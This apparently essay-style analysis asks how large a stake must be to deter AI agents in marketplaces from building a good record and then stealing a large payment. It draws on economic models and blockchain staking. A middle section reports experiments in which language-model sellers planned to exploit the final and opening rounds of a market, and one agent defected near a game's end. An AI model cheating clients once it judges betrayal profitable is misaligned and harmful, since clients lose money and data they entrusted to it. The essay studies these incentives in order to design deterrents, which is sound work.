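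The XZ case is the better parallel for an agent with a long honest record. Jia Tan did real work for years, apparently with the help of fake supporters, and gained permission to make changes without close review. The equivalent for an agent would be the first time a client sends it $20,000 without asking for escrow.

Both cases differ from the $20,000 job in ways that affect how large a stake should be. The packages were free, so there was no transaction value to compare with past jobs. The harm also fell on many users at once. It depended on the contents of their email in the postmark-mcp case, and on which machines the attacker could reach in the XZ case. An agent that charges $5 to sort a client's inbox could also steal much more than $5. A stake or payment limit based only on the price of the job would not account for the rest of the client's possible loss.

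### Agents near the end of a game

People chose to run these attacks. A few experiments offer some evidence on whether an agent might make a similar choice without its operator's knowledge.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated online market where language models acted as sellers and reputation was the only safeguard. Nobody told the sellers to exploit the reputation system, but the researchers probed them for signs that they intended to exploit any of five weaknesses in it. Every seller planned to take advantage of the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer reduce its future sales. The researchers also detected plans to exploit the opening rounds, before feedback had caught up, at a rate of 43.4%, give or take 14 points. This second plan resembles the reputation lag attack in Kerr and Cohen's simulation, although Kerr and Cohen wrote their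 attack in advance.

The 100% figure measures plans, not actual betrayals. The researchers say that the sellers' actions supported their reading of the plans, but a language model can describe a plan that it wouldn't carry out, especially if the probing draws attention to the opportunity. A seller's other instructions also matter. If an operator tells an agent to earn as much as possible in a market with a known last round, cheating in that round follows from the instruction even if nobody mentioned cheating, so a later theft shouldn't come as a complete surprise to the operator.

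Real markets don't usually have an announced last round, so this result is less worrying for an agent that expects to keep its identity for years. But an operator who can register a new identity at any time can choose the old one's last round. An agent that controls its own wallet and registration might be able to do the same.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* mainly measures intentions, while *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives an example of an action. In its repeated game, an agent and its opponent each choose a number every round. The agent's profit changes by

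15 − 2x₁ − x₂

for each small increase in its own number x₁, where x₂ is the opponent's number. This is how profits work for two firms that decide how much to produce. They earn the most together if both choose 3.75. If one of them sticks to that, the other can earn more by choosing 5.625, and if both act selfishly they end up at 5.

In round 6 of one test, the researchers made the opponent jump to 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5. The opponent dropped to 2.5 in the next round, and the agent went back to 3.75. Since the researchers had scripted the betrayal, this shows how an agent responds to cheating but not whether it would cheat first. They then looked at behaviour near the end of the game, and one agent moved to 4.5 in round 9.

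They describe this as a slight defection, which seems fair. If the opponent had stayed at 3.75, the move would have raised the agent's profit for the round by about 8%, from 28.1 to 30.4. The most selfish choice would have earned 31.6. This is only one move by one agent, so it can't show how often agents defect.

Both findings are about how agents behave as the last round approaches. Neither measures how often an agent would cheat because one job was worth far more than all the others, which is the situation in build-then-betray. An experiment to test that would give agents a long series of small jobs followed by a large one, with no known last round, and vary the size of the large job.

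The answer could depend considerably on the model. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six repeated games in groups of copies of the same model. In a weakest-link game, where the least cooperative player typically determines how well the group does, the Claude players received exactly 5 points every time. Llama players averaged 2.44 and GPT players 0.62, with some results as low as −6. In a game about contributions to a shared fund, the three averages were all between 5.1 and 5.6. Results for one model in one game may therefore not apply to another model or game. The scores don't rank the models by honesty, because a low payoff may come from poor coordination as well as from betrayal.

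A build-then-betray strategy also needs a client willing to hand over a large sum, and in agent markets that client may be a language model too. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much money models would entrust to one another in investment games with low, medium and high stakes. With no prior attempt to build trust, two of the three average scores fell between low and high stakes, from 79.2% to 70.8% and from 58.3% to 33.3%. The third was 75% at both levels. This caution offers only a little protection against the $20,000 theft, because two of the three averages were still above 70% at high stakes.

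## When does betrayal pay if reputation is the only penalty?

A client who trusts an agent because of its record is betting that the agent would lose more by cheating than it could steal. Gatta and colleagues give a way to calculate whether it would. Their full model includes a stake, but when the stake is zero, an agent that cheats loses only its future business and what it spends to start again.

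### What the agent compares

The model represents an agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. F is the agent's reputation level, and M, its maturity, is the amount of evidence behind that reputation, with recent activity counting most. Together they determine the volume v(F, M), the money that clients entrust to the agent in one period. The numerical examples use v = √(F × M), so an agent with a perfect rating but almost no history gets little business.

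| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | share of the volume the agent can steal | 0.7 |
| f | fee the agent earns on the volume if honest | 0.06 |
| β | value today of 1 earned next period | 0.9 or 0.95 |
| κ | cost of re-entering the market after cheating | 0.05 |
| Reset state | record after a restart | F = M = 0.01, so volume is 0.01 |

An honest agent collects f × v and decides how much effort q to put into its work, at a cost c(q). Better work brings better feedback s(q), which moves the reputation level a little:

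next F = (1 − λ) × F + λ × s(q)

Here λ is the weight of the latest feedback. Maturity follows a similar rule, with a weight ρ on the latest activity. An agent that cheats takes θ × v, pays κ, and carries on with a worse record. The two choices are worth

honesty now = f × v(F, M) + the best available value of [β × V(next record) − c(q)]

betrayal now = θ × v(F, M) − κ + β × V(record after betrayal)

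where V is the most an agent can earn from a given record onwards if it chooses well in every period. The temptation function Δ is the second value minus the first, and the agent cheats when Δ is positive.

Part of the value of working honestly today is the option to cheat later. An agent may therefore start with a build phase, working honestly this week only because a longer record will let it steal a larger sum next month.

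Gatta and colleagues prove that V never falls as an agent's record improves, so a good record is worth having. But this alone doesn't make a well-rated agent safer. A better record makes the agent more tempted to betray if the money it could steal grows faster than the future fees it would lose, and less tempted if it grows more slowly.

### When a better record raises the temptation

The answer is simplest when records change very slowly. In the limit where λ and ρ are zero, an honest agent keeps its present volume v forever, and one that cheats stays at the reset volume v₀ forever. Effort no longer affects the record, so the agent spends nothing on it. Honesty is then worth the fee in every period:

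honesty = f × v / (1 − β)

With the values in the table, an agent that has just restarted has no reason to cheat again, because it could steal only 0.007 and would pay 0.05 to re-enter. It earns honest fees on the small reset volume, so

betrayal = θ × v − κ + β × f × v₀ / (1 − β)

Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by (1 − β) gives

(1 − β) × Δ = [θ(1 − β) − f] × v + β × f × v₀ − (1 − β) × κ

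Only the first term depends on the agent's record. As reputation grows, temptation rises if θ(1 − β) is greater than f and falls if it is smaller.

These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas. At β = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.01 × v − 0.00446, so betrayal pays once volume exceeds 0.446 of its maximum. An agent with a perfect rating reaches this threshold at a maturity of about 0.2. At β = 0.95, the right-hand side is −0.025 × v − 0.00193, which is negative at every volume and becomes more negative as the record improves, so betrayal never pays.

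Suppose a period is a week and the most trusted agent handles $1,000 a week. The re-entry cost is then $50, and an agent that restarts handles $10 a week.

| Weekly volume | Honesty, β = 0.9 | Betrayal, β = 0.9 | Honesty, β = 0.95 | Betrayal, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $95 | $240 | $101 |
| $446 | $268 | $268 | $535 | $274 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | $1,200 | $661 |

Stealing 70% of a week's volume brings in as much as 11.7 weeks of fees at 6%. All present and future fees are worth 10 weeks of fees at β = 0.9 and 20 weeks at β = 0.95. Betrayal therefore pays when β is below about 0.914.

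At β = 0.91, temptation grows with reputation, but the re-entry cost keeps it below zero even at full volume. With these numbers, the most trusted agent cheats only if β is below about 0.909.

Those agents are very impatient if a period is a week. An interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a weekly β of about 0.999, and at that β a well-established agent would lose far more by betraying a client than it could steal. A weekly β of 0.9 makes sense mainly for an operator that sees about a one in ten chance each week of going out of business, perhaps because a better model will replace its agent. An operator's plans to stay or leave therefore matter more than its rating, and clients can't see those plans.

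The ratio of θ to f also differs between kinds of work. A 6% fee suits an agent that handles other people's money, such as one that places orders for clients. If an agent instead sells its own work for payment in advance, can keep the whole payment, and makes a 25% profit when honest, as in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, one period's theft is worth only four periods of profit. For an agent that passes on clients' money for a 1% fee and could keep all of it, one period's theft is worth 100 periods of profit.

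Gatta and colleagues compared the slow-update formula with a full numerical solution at β = 0.9. The two methods gave almost the same threshold when λ and ρ were 0.001, but their thresholds differed more as these weights rose towards 0.2. Temptation, which had risen steadily with reputation, also began to fall in some parts of the range.

An agent that restarts needs nearly 600 periods of perfect feedback to raise its reputation level from 0.01 to 0.45 when λ is 0.001, but only six when λ is 0.1. Today's registries are closer to the faster case. On an ERC-8004 registry, a new identity has an average of 100 after a single perfect rating. Maturity should take longer to rebuild, but that matters only if clients check it. If they rely on the average alone, the formula greatly overestimates how long a cheat's reputation stays low.

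The example also overstates the profit from honest work. Under the paper's cost function, the effort needed to hold a perfect rating costs 0.125 per period, or $125 a week here, while the fee at full volume is $60, so no agent would keep a perfect rating for long. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that never cheat, the best level of effort falls as the rating rises, although it increases with maturity. A highly rated agent may therefore let its work get worse and keep earning from its reputation without stealing anything.

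### Cheating without losing the record

So far, the cheat has had to start again. If it keeps part of its record instead, betrayal becomes more attractive, because the theft is the same size and the agent has more business afterwards. For a given value function V, the difference in temptation is

Δ(keeps the record) − Δ(restarts) = β × [V(damaged record) − V(reset record)]

This is positive or zero whenever the damaged record is at least as good as a new one, as it usually is for an established agent. In the $20,000 example, the average barely moved and the count of past jobs didn't fall.

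In the extreme case, a theft has no lasting effect on the agent's record. Cheating then doesn't change the agent's future income, so only this week's income matters. Even if the agent still had to pay the $50, cheating would pay at any volume above about $78 a week, however patient the agent was. Cheating never paid when the agent was forced to restart and β was 0.95.

The proof holds V fixed, so it ignores that an agent has more to gain from building up its record if it can cheat and keep that record. This raises the value of staying honest for now. Gatta and colleagues solved the whole problem numerically and found that cheating still generally paid at fewer records when the agent was forced to restart.

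A registry can't force a restart by itself, since the old identity and its ratings stay online, but clients can force one by refusing any agent with a proven theft, whatever its average rating. The operator will then open a new identity if that costs less than keeping the old one.

### One job far larger than the rest

In this model, volume changes gradually with an agent's record. An agent moves from $200 to $210 to $220 a week, and no single job is much larger than usual. In the example, by contrast, the 201st job was 4,000 times the size of the one before.

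A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent that normally handles v per period gets one unusual period with volume J, and expects to return to v afterwards. In the slow-update limit, it cheats if

(θ − f) × J > κ + β × f × (v − v₀) / (1 − β)

The agent with β = 0.95 and $1,000 a week, which would never cheat in the original model, now cheats in any week when clients entrust it with more than about $1,840. At β = 0.99, the threshold rises to about $9,270. This is a rough extension of the model, not a result from the paper, but it suggests that ordinary patience offers little protection against a job thousands of times the normal size.

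The unusual week can consist of many ordinary jobs instead of a large one. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, point out that an agent can work on many jobs at once because its operator can run copies of it, and that the main limit is the cost of computing. An agent that normally takes 20 prepaid orders a week could accept 40 of the usual size and deliver none of them. Richardson's last series of eBay auctions worked in much the same way.

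In *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) let the temptation to betray vary from job to job. In each period, every client meets a random agent, sees a summary of its record and decides whether to trust it. If the client refuses, both get nothing. If the client trusts the agent and the agent does the job honestly, each gets 1. If the agent betrays, the client loses 1 and the agent gets 1 + x, where x is the temptation. The agent learns x before it acts, but the client never learns it. The agent survives to the next period with probability s, which plays the same role as β.

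The record is a count of betrayals, or black marks, and clients stop trusting an agent when the count reaches a limit. If W(b) is the value of an agent's future with b marks, and the record is accurate, the agent betrays when

x > s × [W(b) − W(b + 1)]

The right-hand side is what the agent would lose from one more mark. Most temptations may fall below this level, so an agent can work honestly for a long time and then cheat when a large enough x appears, without any change in its character or plans.

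One of the paper's examples comes close to build-then-betray. The survival probability is 0.6, one betrayal ends the agent's career, and the temptation to betray, x, is 2 on nine jobs out of ten and 10 on the rest. The equations give a career worth about 4.35 and a threshold of 2.6, so the agent stays honest when x is 2 and betrays when it is 10. Clients know this and still trust the agent, because they gain more from nine honest jobs than they lose from one betrayal.

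The agent stays honest on ordinary jobs partly because it hopes for a large theft later. If x were always 2, an honest career would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, of which 1.5 would come from future jobs. The agent would give up that 1.5 to gain 2, so it would cheat on its first job. Aperjis and colleagues make a similar comparison in which the only temptations are 1 and 2, and clients there refuse to trust anyone. In the $20,000 example, the agent might likewise do the first 200 jobs honestly because its operator is waiting for a job like the 201st.

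With a 25% profit margin, the agent would earn $5,000 by doing the $20,000 job honestly, so cheating brings in an extra $15,000. A $5 job earns $1.25. Ignoring discounting, the agent would have to expect 12,000 more $5 jobs, or three more $20,000 jobs, for honesty to pay as well as theft. A large job is therefore most dangerous when the agent doesn't expect others like it.

### A clean record and the next temptation

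In the same paper's model, agents betray less often as their black marks accumulate, because another mark does more harm to an agent near the limit than to one with a clean record. In one example, the survival probability is 0.98, temptations are evenly spread between 0 and 30, and clients tolerate up to ten marks. The equations then imply that an agent with no marks betrays on about 48% of its jobs, one with eight marks betrays on about 18%, and one with nine marks never betrays.

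This holds only because all the agents in the model are alike. In a real market, black marks may also show which sellers are less honest. Aperjis and colleagues cite evidence that eBay sellers take less time to get from their first negative rating to their second than they took to get the first, and say that differences between sellers could explain this.

They also prove that telling clients how many jobs an agent has done does not increase the number of betrayals clients can safely forgive. If clients forgave more betrayals by agents with long histories, those agents could cheat so often that clients would no longer gain by trusting them. A registry's count of 200 ratings may help a client estimate an agent's competence, but in this model it is no reason to forgive more betrayals.

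Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) assumes instead that partners differ in ways nobody can see. Someone has to rely on a partner who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposed ones. Past behaviour is the only guide, so an enemy has a reason to act like a friend until it wins better opportunities, then exploit them. But a partner can also become credible by being reliable over a long period, and this can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract.

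How much a client should learn from the 200 good jobs depends on what a dishonest operator would have done with them. Suppose a share p of operators are honest, and a dishonest one does each cheap job properly with probability h. After n good jobs, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the operator is honest at

p / (p + (1 − p) × hⁿ)

Good work is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest operator might have cheated on it. Let p, the client's initial estimate that the operator is honest, be 80%. If dishonest operators cheat on one cheap job in a hundred, 200 good jobs raise the estimate to about 97%. If they never cheat on a $5 job, the estimate stays at 80% even after 10,000 jobs, and the client would then be sending $20,000 to an agent with a one in five chance of having a dishonest operator.

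Neither model covers the whole build-then-betray strategy. Aperjis and colleagues assume that temptations arrive at random and that a good record doesn't attract larger ones. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a good record does attract more money, but the amount rises smoothly. In build-then-betray, the record attracts an unusually large job. An agent with some control over which jobs it gets can also look for such a job, which would make the strategy more profitable than either model implies.

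### The price of a fresh start

In the black-mark model, agents cannot reset their identities. If an agent could return at once with a clean record, a mark would do it no harm. Its threshold would drop to zero, it would give in to every temptation, and clients would trust nobody. Trust therefore requires a new identity to be worth less than an established one.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention that achieves this. Newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built a good reputation. A cheat who changes identity has to go through this again. Honest newcomers go through it too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

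Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one that imposes dues on honest newcomers. Their proof is for a game with many players who meet at random, live for a limited time, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. Because of these mistakes, a rule that punishes cheats will sometimes punish honest players as well, so even established players may face dues again.

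In the model by Gatta and colleagues, dues would work like a higher re-entry cost κ. Under the slow-update formula with β = 0.9, betrayal pays at any volume above 10κ − 0.054. Raising the cost from $50 to about $105 would make the most trusted agent honest. That is less than two weeks of fees at full volume, so a serious operator could afford it. But if κ falls to $6, betrayal pays at every volume, and registering a new identity may cost less than that.

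Having to rebuild a reputation deters betrayal only if the build phase leaves the agent worse off, and it usually doesn't. The agent that did 200 jobs at $5 made about $250 in profit at a 25% margin, so having to do them again would hardly be a punishment. An operator that fakes its ratings skips even that work.

Dues would have to be about $15,000 to deter cheating on the $20,000 job, because cheating earns that much extra profit. An honest agent that earns $1.25 a job would need 12,000 jobs to recover them, so most small agents would never enter the market. Dues of any size also deter only operators that want to come back.

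## How large must a stake be, and what does it cost honest agents?

Dues fail against an operator that plans to leave. A stake can deter that operator too, because it has already handed over the money it stands to lose. How much it must hand over depends on four amounts:

- **G** is the extra one-time gain from betraying the client instead of doing the job honestly.
- **L** is the future income the operator loses if it is caught.
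- **S** is the stake.
- **d** is the chance that someone proves the misconduct in time to take the stake.

An operator that cheats gains G for certain and loses S + L with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

d × (S + L) ≥ G

which means that the stake must satisfy

S ≥ G/d − L

At a 25% profit margin, stealing the $20,000 in the running example brought in $15,000 more than doing the job. A 10% margin is a more cautious basis for setting a stake. An honest agent earns only $2,000 at that margin, so G, the extra gain from stealing, is $18,000. Suppose the operator would also lose $3,000 in future income. If proof is certain, the stake must be at least $15,000. If the chance of proof is 50%, the stake must be at least $33,000, which is more than the price of the job.

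| Chance of proof | Stake needed | Stake needed if L is zero | Largest gain that a $1,000 stake deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15,000 | $18,000 | $4,000 |
| 80% | $19,500 | $22,500 | $3,200 |
| 50% | $33,000 | $36,000 | $2,000 |

The last column, where L is again $3,000, shows the problem with a fixed stake. An agent that locks $1,000 when it registers has staked far more than it needs for 200 jobs at $5 each, and far too little for job 201.

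L is the least reliable number in the calculation. At a 10% margin, an agent makes 50 cents on a $5 job, so an L of $3,000 is the profit on 6,000 more jobs. Outsiders can't check whether the operator expects that much work, and an operator that plans to leave has no future income to lose. To deter that operator, a marketplace has to use the column where L is zero.

The formula also assumes that the operator keeps its future income if nobody proves the theft. But clients may leave over a complaint alone, in which case the condition becomes dS + L ≥ G, and the required stake at a 50% chance of proof falls from $33,000 to $30,000. Changing this assumption affects the stake less than changing the chance of proof does.

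Setting the stake as a percentage of the price is a reasonable shortcut only if the percentage reflects what the agent could gain. In the example, it ranges from 75% of the price when proof is certain to 165% when the chance of proof is 50%. Bisq, a network for trading cryptocurrencies, had default deposits of 5% of the trade in 2019. *Increase security deposits to avoid future trades and mediation* (chimp1984, 2019) proposed raising them to 20% for buyers and 15% for sellers. Both sides trade the same amount of money, but buyers would deposit more because they can reverse a payment after the trade.

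### Several jobs at once

If three clients each send the agent $20,000 in the same week, the operator gains an extra $54,000 by betraying all three. It still has only one reputation to lose, so L remains $3,000, and if the betrayal is certain to be proved, the stake must be $51,000.

Three separate stakes of $15,000 would not be enough. The operator would lose $45,000 in stakes and $3,000 in future income, and come out $6,000 ahead. Each client would see a stake large enough for its own job, but the marketplace would have subtracted the $3,000 from all three stakes, although the operator could lose that income only once.

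For n equal jobs open at once, if a single ruling settles them all, the rule becomes

S ≥ n × G/d − L

With ten jobs and certain proof, the stake must be $177,000, or $17,700 a job. The agent's reputation now covers less than 2% of the gain.

Marketplaces that can't see one another's jobs can make the same mistake. If three marketplaces each give the agent credit for the same $3,000 of future income, the stakes they require will total $6,000 too little. A marketplace that sees only its own part of an agent's business would do better to give no credit for future income.

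Letting the agent pledge one $15,000 stake to all three clients would be worse still. The operator would then steal an extra $54,000 and lose $18,000. Blockchains already have this problem on a large scale. Validators, who confirm transactions, lock up stakes that they forfeit for misconduct, and restaking networks let them pledge the same stake to several services. Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025), in *Elastic Restaking Networks*, put the deposits in such networks at over $20 billion. In their model, a validator that attacks several services loses the sum of the amounts it pledged to them, up to its whole stake. The attack is profitable when the combined prizes exceed what the attackers lose.

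A service in such a network can look safe when it isn't. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) gives an example with three services, each worth 1 to an attacker, and three validators with a stake of 1 each. Every validator backs two of the services, so each service has a stake of 2 behind a possible theft of 1. An attack on a service requires all the validators that back it. If one validator drops out, the other two can attack all three services together, gaining 3 and losing their combined stake of 2. A client that compared the stake only with the value of its own job would miss this risk.

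Durvasula and Roughgarden recommend a buffer between the total stake and the total profit from attacks. They prove that if the stake always exceeds the profit by 10%, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stakes can grow to at most 1.1% of all stakes, however many attacks follow. The bound applies to networks of many validators, but a single agent needs a buffer too. If it stakes exactly $51,000 in a cryptocurrency, a small fall in the currency's price would make the triple theft profitable.

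Bar-Zur and Eyal find that limited reuse of a stake can make a network harder to attack than separate stakes would. But in their model, an attack on a service requires a set share of the stake behind it, which may belong to several validators, while an agent can rob its clients alone. The safe way for one agent to reuse a stake is to settle each job before starting the next.

A trade split into smaller steps needs a smaller stake, because less is outstanding at any moment. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments* (2021) studies traders who exchange assets in many small packets instead of all at once. An earlier proposal required collateral at least equal to everything locked in the trade. With packets, a small amount of collateral is enough to stop either trader from walking away. The amount needed grows with price volatility, since a large price movement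 makes quitting more attractive.

The stake therefore has to track the agent's total open exposure and be in place before that exposure rises. Collateral based on past sales arrives too late. Antom, a payment company, describes "rolling collateral" in which it keeps a percentage of each batch of a merchant's takings and releases it after a set time. If a marketplace kept 10%, it would hold at most $100 from the agent's first 200 jobs and $2,000 from the payment for job 201. The operator could take the other $18,000 and leave.

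### How much of a stake can future income replace?

Gatta and colleagues' model also has a version in which the agent posts a stake equal to a fixed share *z* of its volume. Locking up the money costs the agent a fraction *a* of the stake each period, because the operator could have used it elsewhere.

Take the most trusted agent again, with a volume of $1,000 a week, 70% of which it can steal, a fee of 6% and a re-entry cost of $50. Its extra gain from one week's theft is $640. If the stake has to deter the theft without any help from future fees, only the $50 can be subtracted, which leaves $590. The honest agent also pays to hold the stake that week, so the stake has to be a little larger. Gatta and colleagues give the one-period threshold as

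z = (θ − f − κ/v) / (1 − a)

where θ, f, κ and v mean the same as before. If a is 0.03 and full volume counts as 1, z is 0.59/0.97, or about 0.61. The agent must stake $608.

The threshold is much lower once future fees count. In the limit where records change very slowly, and with β at 0.9, betrayal was worth only $55 more to this agent than honesty ($655 against $600). A cheat loses every dollar staked, but each dollar also costs an honest agent 3 cents a week from now on, which is worth 30 cents today. Each dollar staked therefore reduces the advantage of betrayal by only about 70 cents, so the stake must be $79, or about 0.08 of volume. Neither 0.61 nor 0.08 appears in the paper, but both follow from its formulas.

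Both cases use the same rule for sizing a stake, with different values of L. The lower figure is safe only if the agent's future fees are as valuable as the model assumes and its volume never jumps. If the same agent receives $20,000 in one week and expects $1,000 a week afterwards, the extra gain is $12,800, while the lost fees and re-entry cost are still worth only $585. The stake must then be at least $12,215, or 61% of that week's volume, even before the cost of holding it. A stake of 8% would be $1,600. Build-then-betray depends on a job far larger than the rest, so the one-period threshold is the better guide to it.

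### Should a good record earn a lower stake?

Several people have proposed that agents with good records should stake less. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread suggests a stake that rises with the value of the tasks an agent may accept. Good feedback would earn the agent reputation tokens, which it could use to reduce its collateral, sell, or lend to a new agent as an endorsement. If the new agent misbehaved, the lender would lose some of its tokens. An article on HackerNoon, a technology site, suggests that an agent with a $10,000 stake and 500 completed jobs might qualify for terms that would otherwise require a $50,000 stake.

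The article doesn't derive this figure, but we can check it against the stake rule. A discount of $40,000 is safe only if the record makes the operator's future income worth at least $40,000 more. That would take 80,000 more jobs for an agent that earns 50 cents a job, but only 80 for one that earns $500. A discount based on the number of completed jobs wouldn't reflect this difference, so it would bring value imbalance into the stake as well as the score.

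Even a modest discount on the stake can make betrayal profitable. If a marketplace halves the $15,000 stake because the agent has a perfect average, the operator risks only $7,500 and $3,000 of future income for a gain of $18,000. The $15,000 figure already subtracts the value of the agent's reputation, so the discount counts that reputation a second time.

A discount on the deposit gives the operator something extra to lose. *Balance* (Harz, Gudgeon and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that lowers deposits where protocols demand more than they need. An agent's deposit shrinks as it builds a reputation, but after one malicious act the agent must start again with the highest deposit (Sabancilar, 2020, *Paper Review*).

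The threat of a higher deposit is a weak deterrent, though. Suppose that a good record lowers the stake by $10,000, that locked money costs the operator 10% a year, and that an operator that cheats needs a year to earn the discount back. Cheating then costs it $1,000 in lost savings, which replaces only a tenth of the $10,000 that the discount removed from the penalty. An operator that can rebuild its record in a month loses less than $100 in savings, and one that leaves the market never has to post the higher deposit.

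There is more room for a discount if the original stake was larger than necessary. *Secure Collateral Reduction for Many Protocols (trusty)* extends the idea in *Balance* to agents that work with several protocols. It is meant for protocols that require more collateral than the amount at risk, or that have no clear figure for the risk. These protocols must also be able to reach a final decision on whether an agent behaved. An entry for *Balance* (2019) in a British assessment of university research reports a 10% saving in XCLAIM, a system that connects different blockchains. HackerNoon reports that crypto lenders often require collateral worth 120% to 150% of a loan. A 10% cut would still leave them with 108% to 135%, while the example in the HackerNoon article cuts the stake by 80%.

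If reputation tokens can be traded, an operator that plans to cheat could sell its tokens first, and the buyer would then hold the asset meant to keep the operator honest. To prevent this, the tokens would have to stay locked while any job was open. They would then work like an ordinary stake whose value depends on what buyers will pay for someone else's reputation.

A HackerNoon article argues that reputation helps people decide whom to deal with and on what terms, but concedes that it can't recover a loss. A long record of similar work could justify a lower price for insurance against honest failure. The stake, however, guards against betrayal, and good earlier work doesn't reduce the amount an agent could steal.

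### What locked money costs an honest agent

For an operator that has the money, a stake on a single job is fairly cheap. If capital costs 10% a year, locking up $15,000 for a week costs $29. But the stake has to stay locked until the client has had time to find and report a problem. If the job takes a week and the complaint period is four weeks, the cost rises to $144, or about 7% of the $2,000 profit.

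An agent that does one such job every week has five jobs open at any time. If theft is certain to be proved, the agent needs a stake of $87,000, which costs $8,700 a year out of profits of $104,000. If the chance of proof is only 50%, it needs $177,000, and the cost doubles to about 17% of profits. Honest agents therefore pay more when a marketplace has difficulty proving theft. If the operator in this example has only $15,000, it can take only one job every five weeks and loses four fifths of its business.

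Raising the stake is a bigger problem for small operators. The agent in the running example made about $100 on its first 200 jobs at a 10% margin, so its operator would have to borrow the $15,000 from a lender who was willing to lose it if the agent cheated and who would charge for that risk. The operator could also lose the stake through a wrongful ruling. A 1% chance of that costs $150 a job on average, slightly more than five weeks of interest.

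Gatta and colleagues find two further effects of these costs. The first depends on how patient the operator is. A cheat loses a $100 stake once, while an honest agent pays $3 a week to hold it if a is 0.03. Those payments are worth $30 today if β is 0.9, $60 if it is 0.95 and $150 if it is 0.98. If a exceeds 1 − β, an established agent pays more to hold the stake than a cheat would forfeit, so a larger stake makes honesty less attractive relative to theft.

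Gatta and colleagues show that this does not make a stake backfire in the slow-update limit, where a larger stake never adds to the records at which cheating pays. They assume that a is smaller than the fee f. If a is also larger than 1 − β, then f/(1 − β) is more than 1, and an agent's future fees are worth more than everything it could steal in one period. An operator that patient usually has little reason to cheat even without a stake, as long as its volume is steady. The stake works as intended for operators that are likely to leave, whose β is low, and these are the operators that most need a deterrent.

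The weekly cost, a, also matters. A cost of 3% a week is over 150% a year, which is very high. At 10% a year, a is about 0.002 a week, and the two thresholds fall slightly, from 0.61 and 0.08 to 0.59 and 0.06. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on the stake, or accepting assets that the operator has few other uses for, but such assets may be hard to sell at their stated value when a client needs compensation.

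The second effect is on the quality of work. Gatta and colleagues prove that among agents that always behave honestly, effort never rises with the stake requirement and may fall. With a at 0.03, a stake of 0.08 of volume leaves the agent about $5.76 of its $6 fee on every $100, and a stake of 0.61 leaves about $4.20. With the larger stake, the agent earns less from any extra business, so it has less reason to do the careful work that would attract it. They conclude that a protocol should choose the smallest stake that still prevents betrayal. This is hard to do with a fixed stake when one client may offer $5 and the next $20,000.

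Gatta and colleagues don't analyse over-staking, their term for when the stake costs more to hold than the agent earns in fees. It happens when a × z is greater than f. With a 6% fee and a at 0.03, the stake would have to be more than twice the volume. An agent that passes on clients' money for a 1% fee would reach that point with a stake of a third of its volume, although it might be able to steal the whole volume. If holding the stake cost 10% a year, the same agent could stake its whole volume and still keep about four fifths of its fee. Gatta and colleagues suspect that over-staking could be self-defeating, because honest work would lose money and more agents would cheat, but they leave the question to future research.

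### The rule in blockchain security

Blockchain designers use a similar rule. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) treats a blockchain as safe if the cost of corruption exceeds the profit from corruption. The cost is the least an attacker must lose to attack successfully, and the profit is the most an attacker could gain. This is the rule for agents when betrayal is certain to be proved and future income is not counted.

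In June 2023, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets but had only about $33 billion staked to protect them. An attacker would need to control a third of the validators and would forfeit their stakes, about $11 billion. Deb and colleagues argue that the system can still be safe because an attacker can't steal all the assets. The danger comes from transactions that lead someone to act outside the blockchain, such as a deposit that the attacker reverses after an exchange has paid out money for it. An agent's stake likewise has to match what the agent can take. An agent that can place trades for a client but can't withdraw the money needs a smaller stake than one that can do both.

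The comparison is less helpful when it comes to proof. In that calculation, validators lose their stakes for faults such as signing two conflicting versions of the record, which software can detect and trace to a particular validator. It is much harder to establish whether a $20,000 report is fraudulent or merely bad, so d is lower for agents and the stake has to be higher.

Deb and colleagues also show why a shared loss is a poor substitute for a stake. An attacker can bribe validators even when an attack would destroy the value of their tokens, a loss that some people expect to deter them. Suppose the attacker offers each validator slightly more than its normal reward if the attack fails, and a tiny payment if it succeeds. A validator that refuses still loses the value of its tokens if the others accept. Accepting is the better choice whatever the others do, and the attack costs almost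 nothing. An agent marketplace that relied on operators to protect the price of its token would have the same weakness, because a thief would keep the stolen money while everyone shared the loss.

### Gains outside the job

The profit from corruption includes money made elsewhere. Deb and colleagues count bets on financial markets, where an attacker can profit from price movements the attack causes. Bar-Zur and Eyal model an outsider who pays validators to attack, and they call a network robust against a given budget if validators who received that budget would still lose money by attacking. By this test, any bribe makes the $15,000 stake in the example too small. If a rival would pay $25,000 to have the client cheated, the stake must be $40,000.

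Stolen data is an even harder case. Suppose the agent does the $20,000 job well but also copies the client's customer list and sells it for $30,000. The client may never learn about the copy. If the chance of proving the theft is 10%, the stake must be $297,000, nearly fifteen times the price of the job.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent's fee is a poor measure of the risk of hiring it. Clients often have to give an agent access to money, code, passwords or data before they can check its work. An agent that changes a company's software can cause an outage that costs far more than its fee, and an agent with access to private files can disclose or misuse them.

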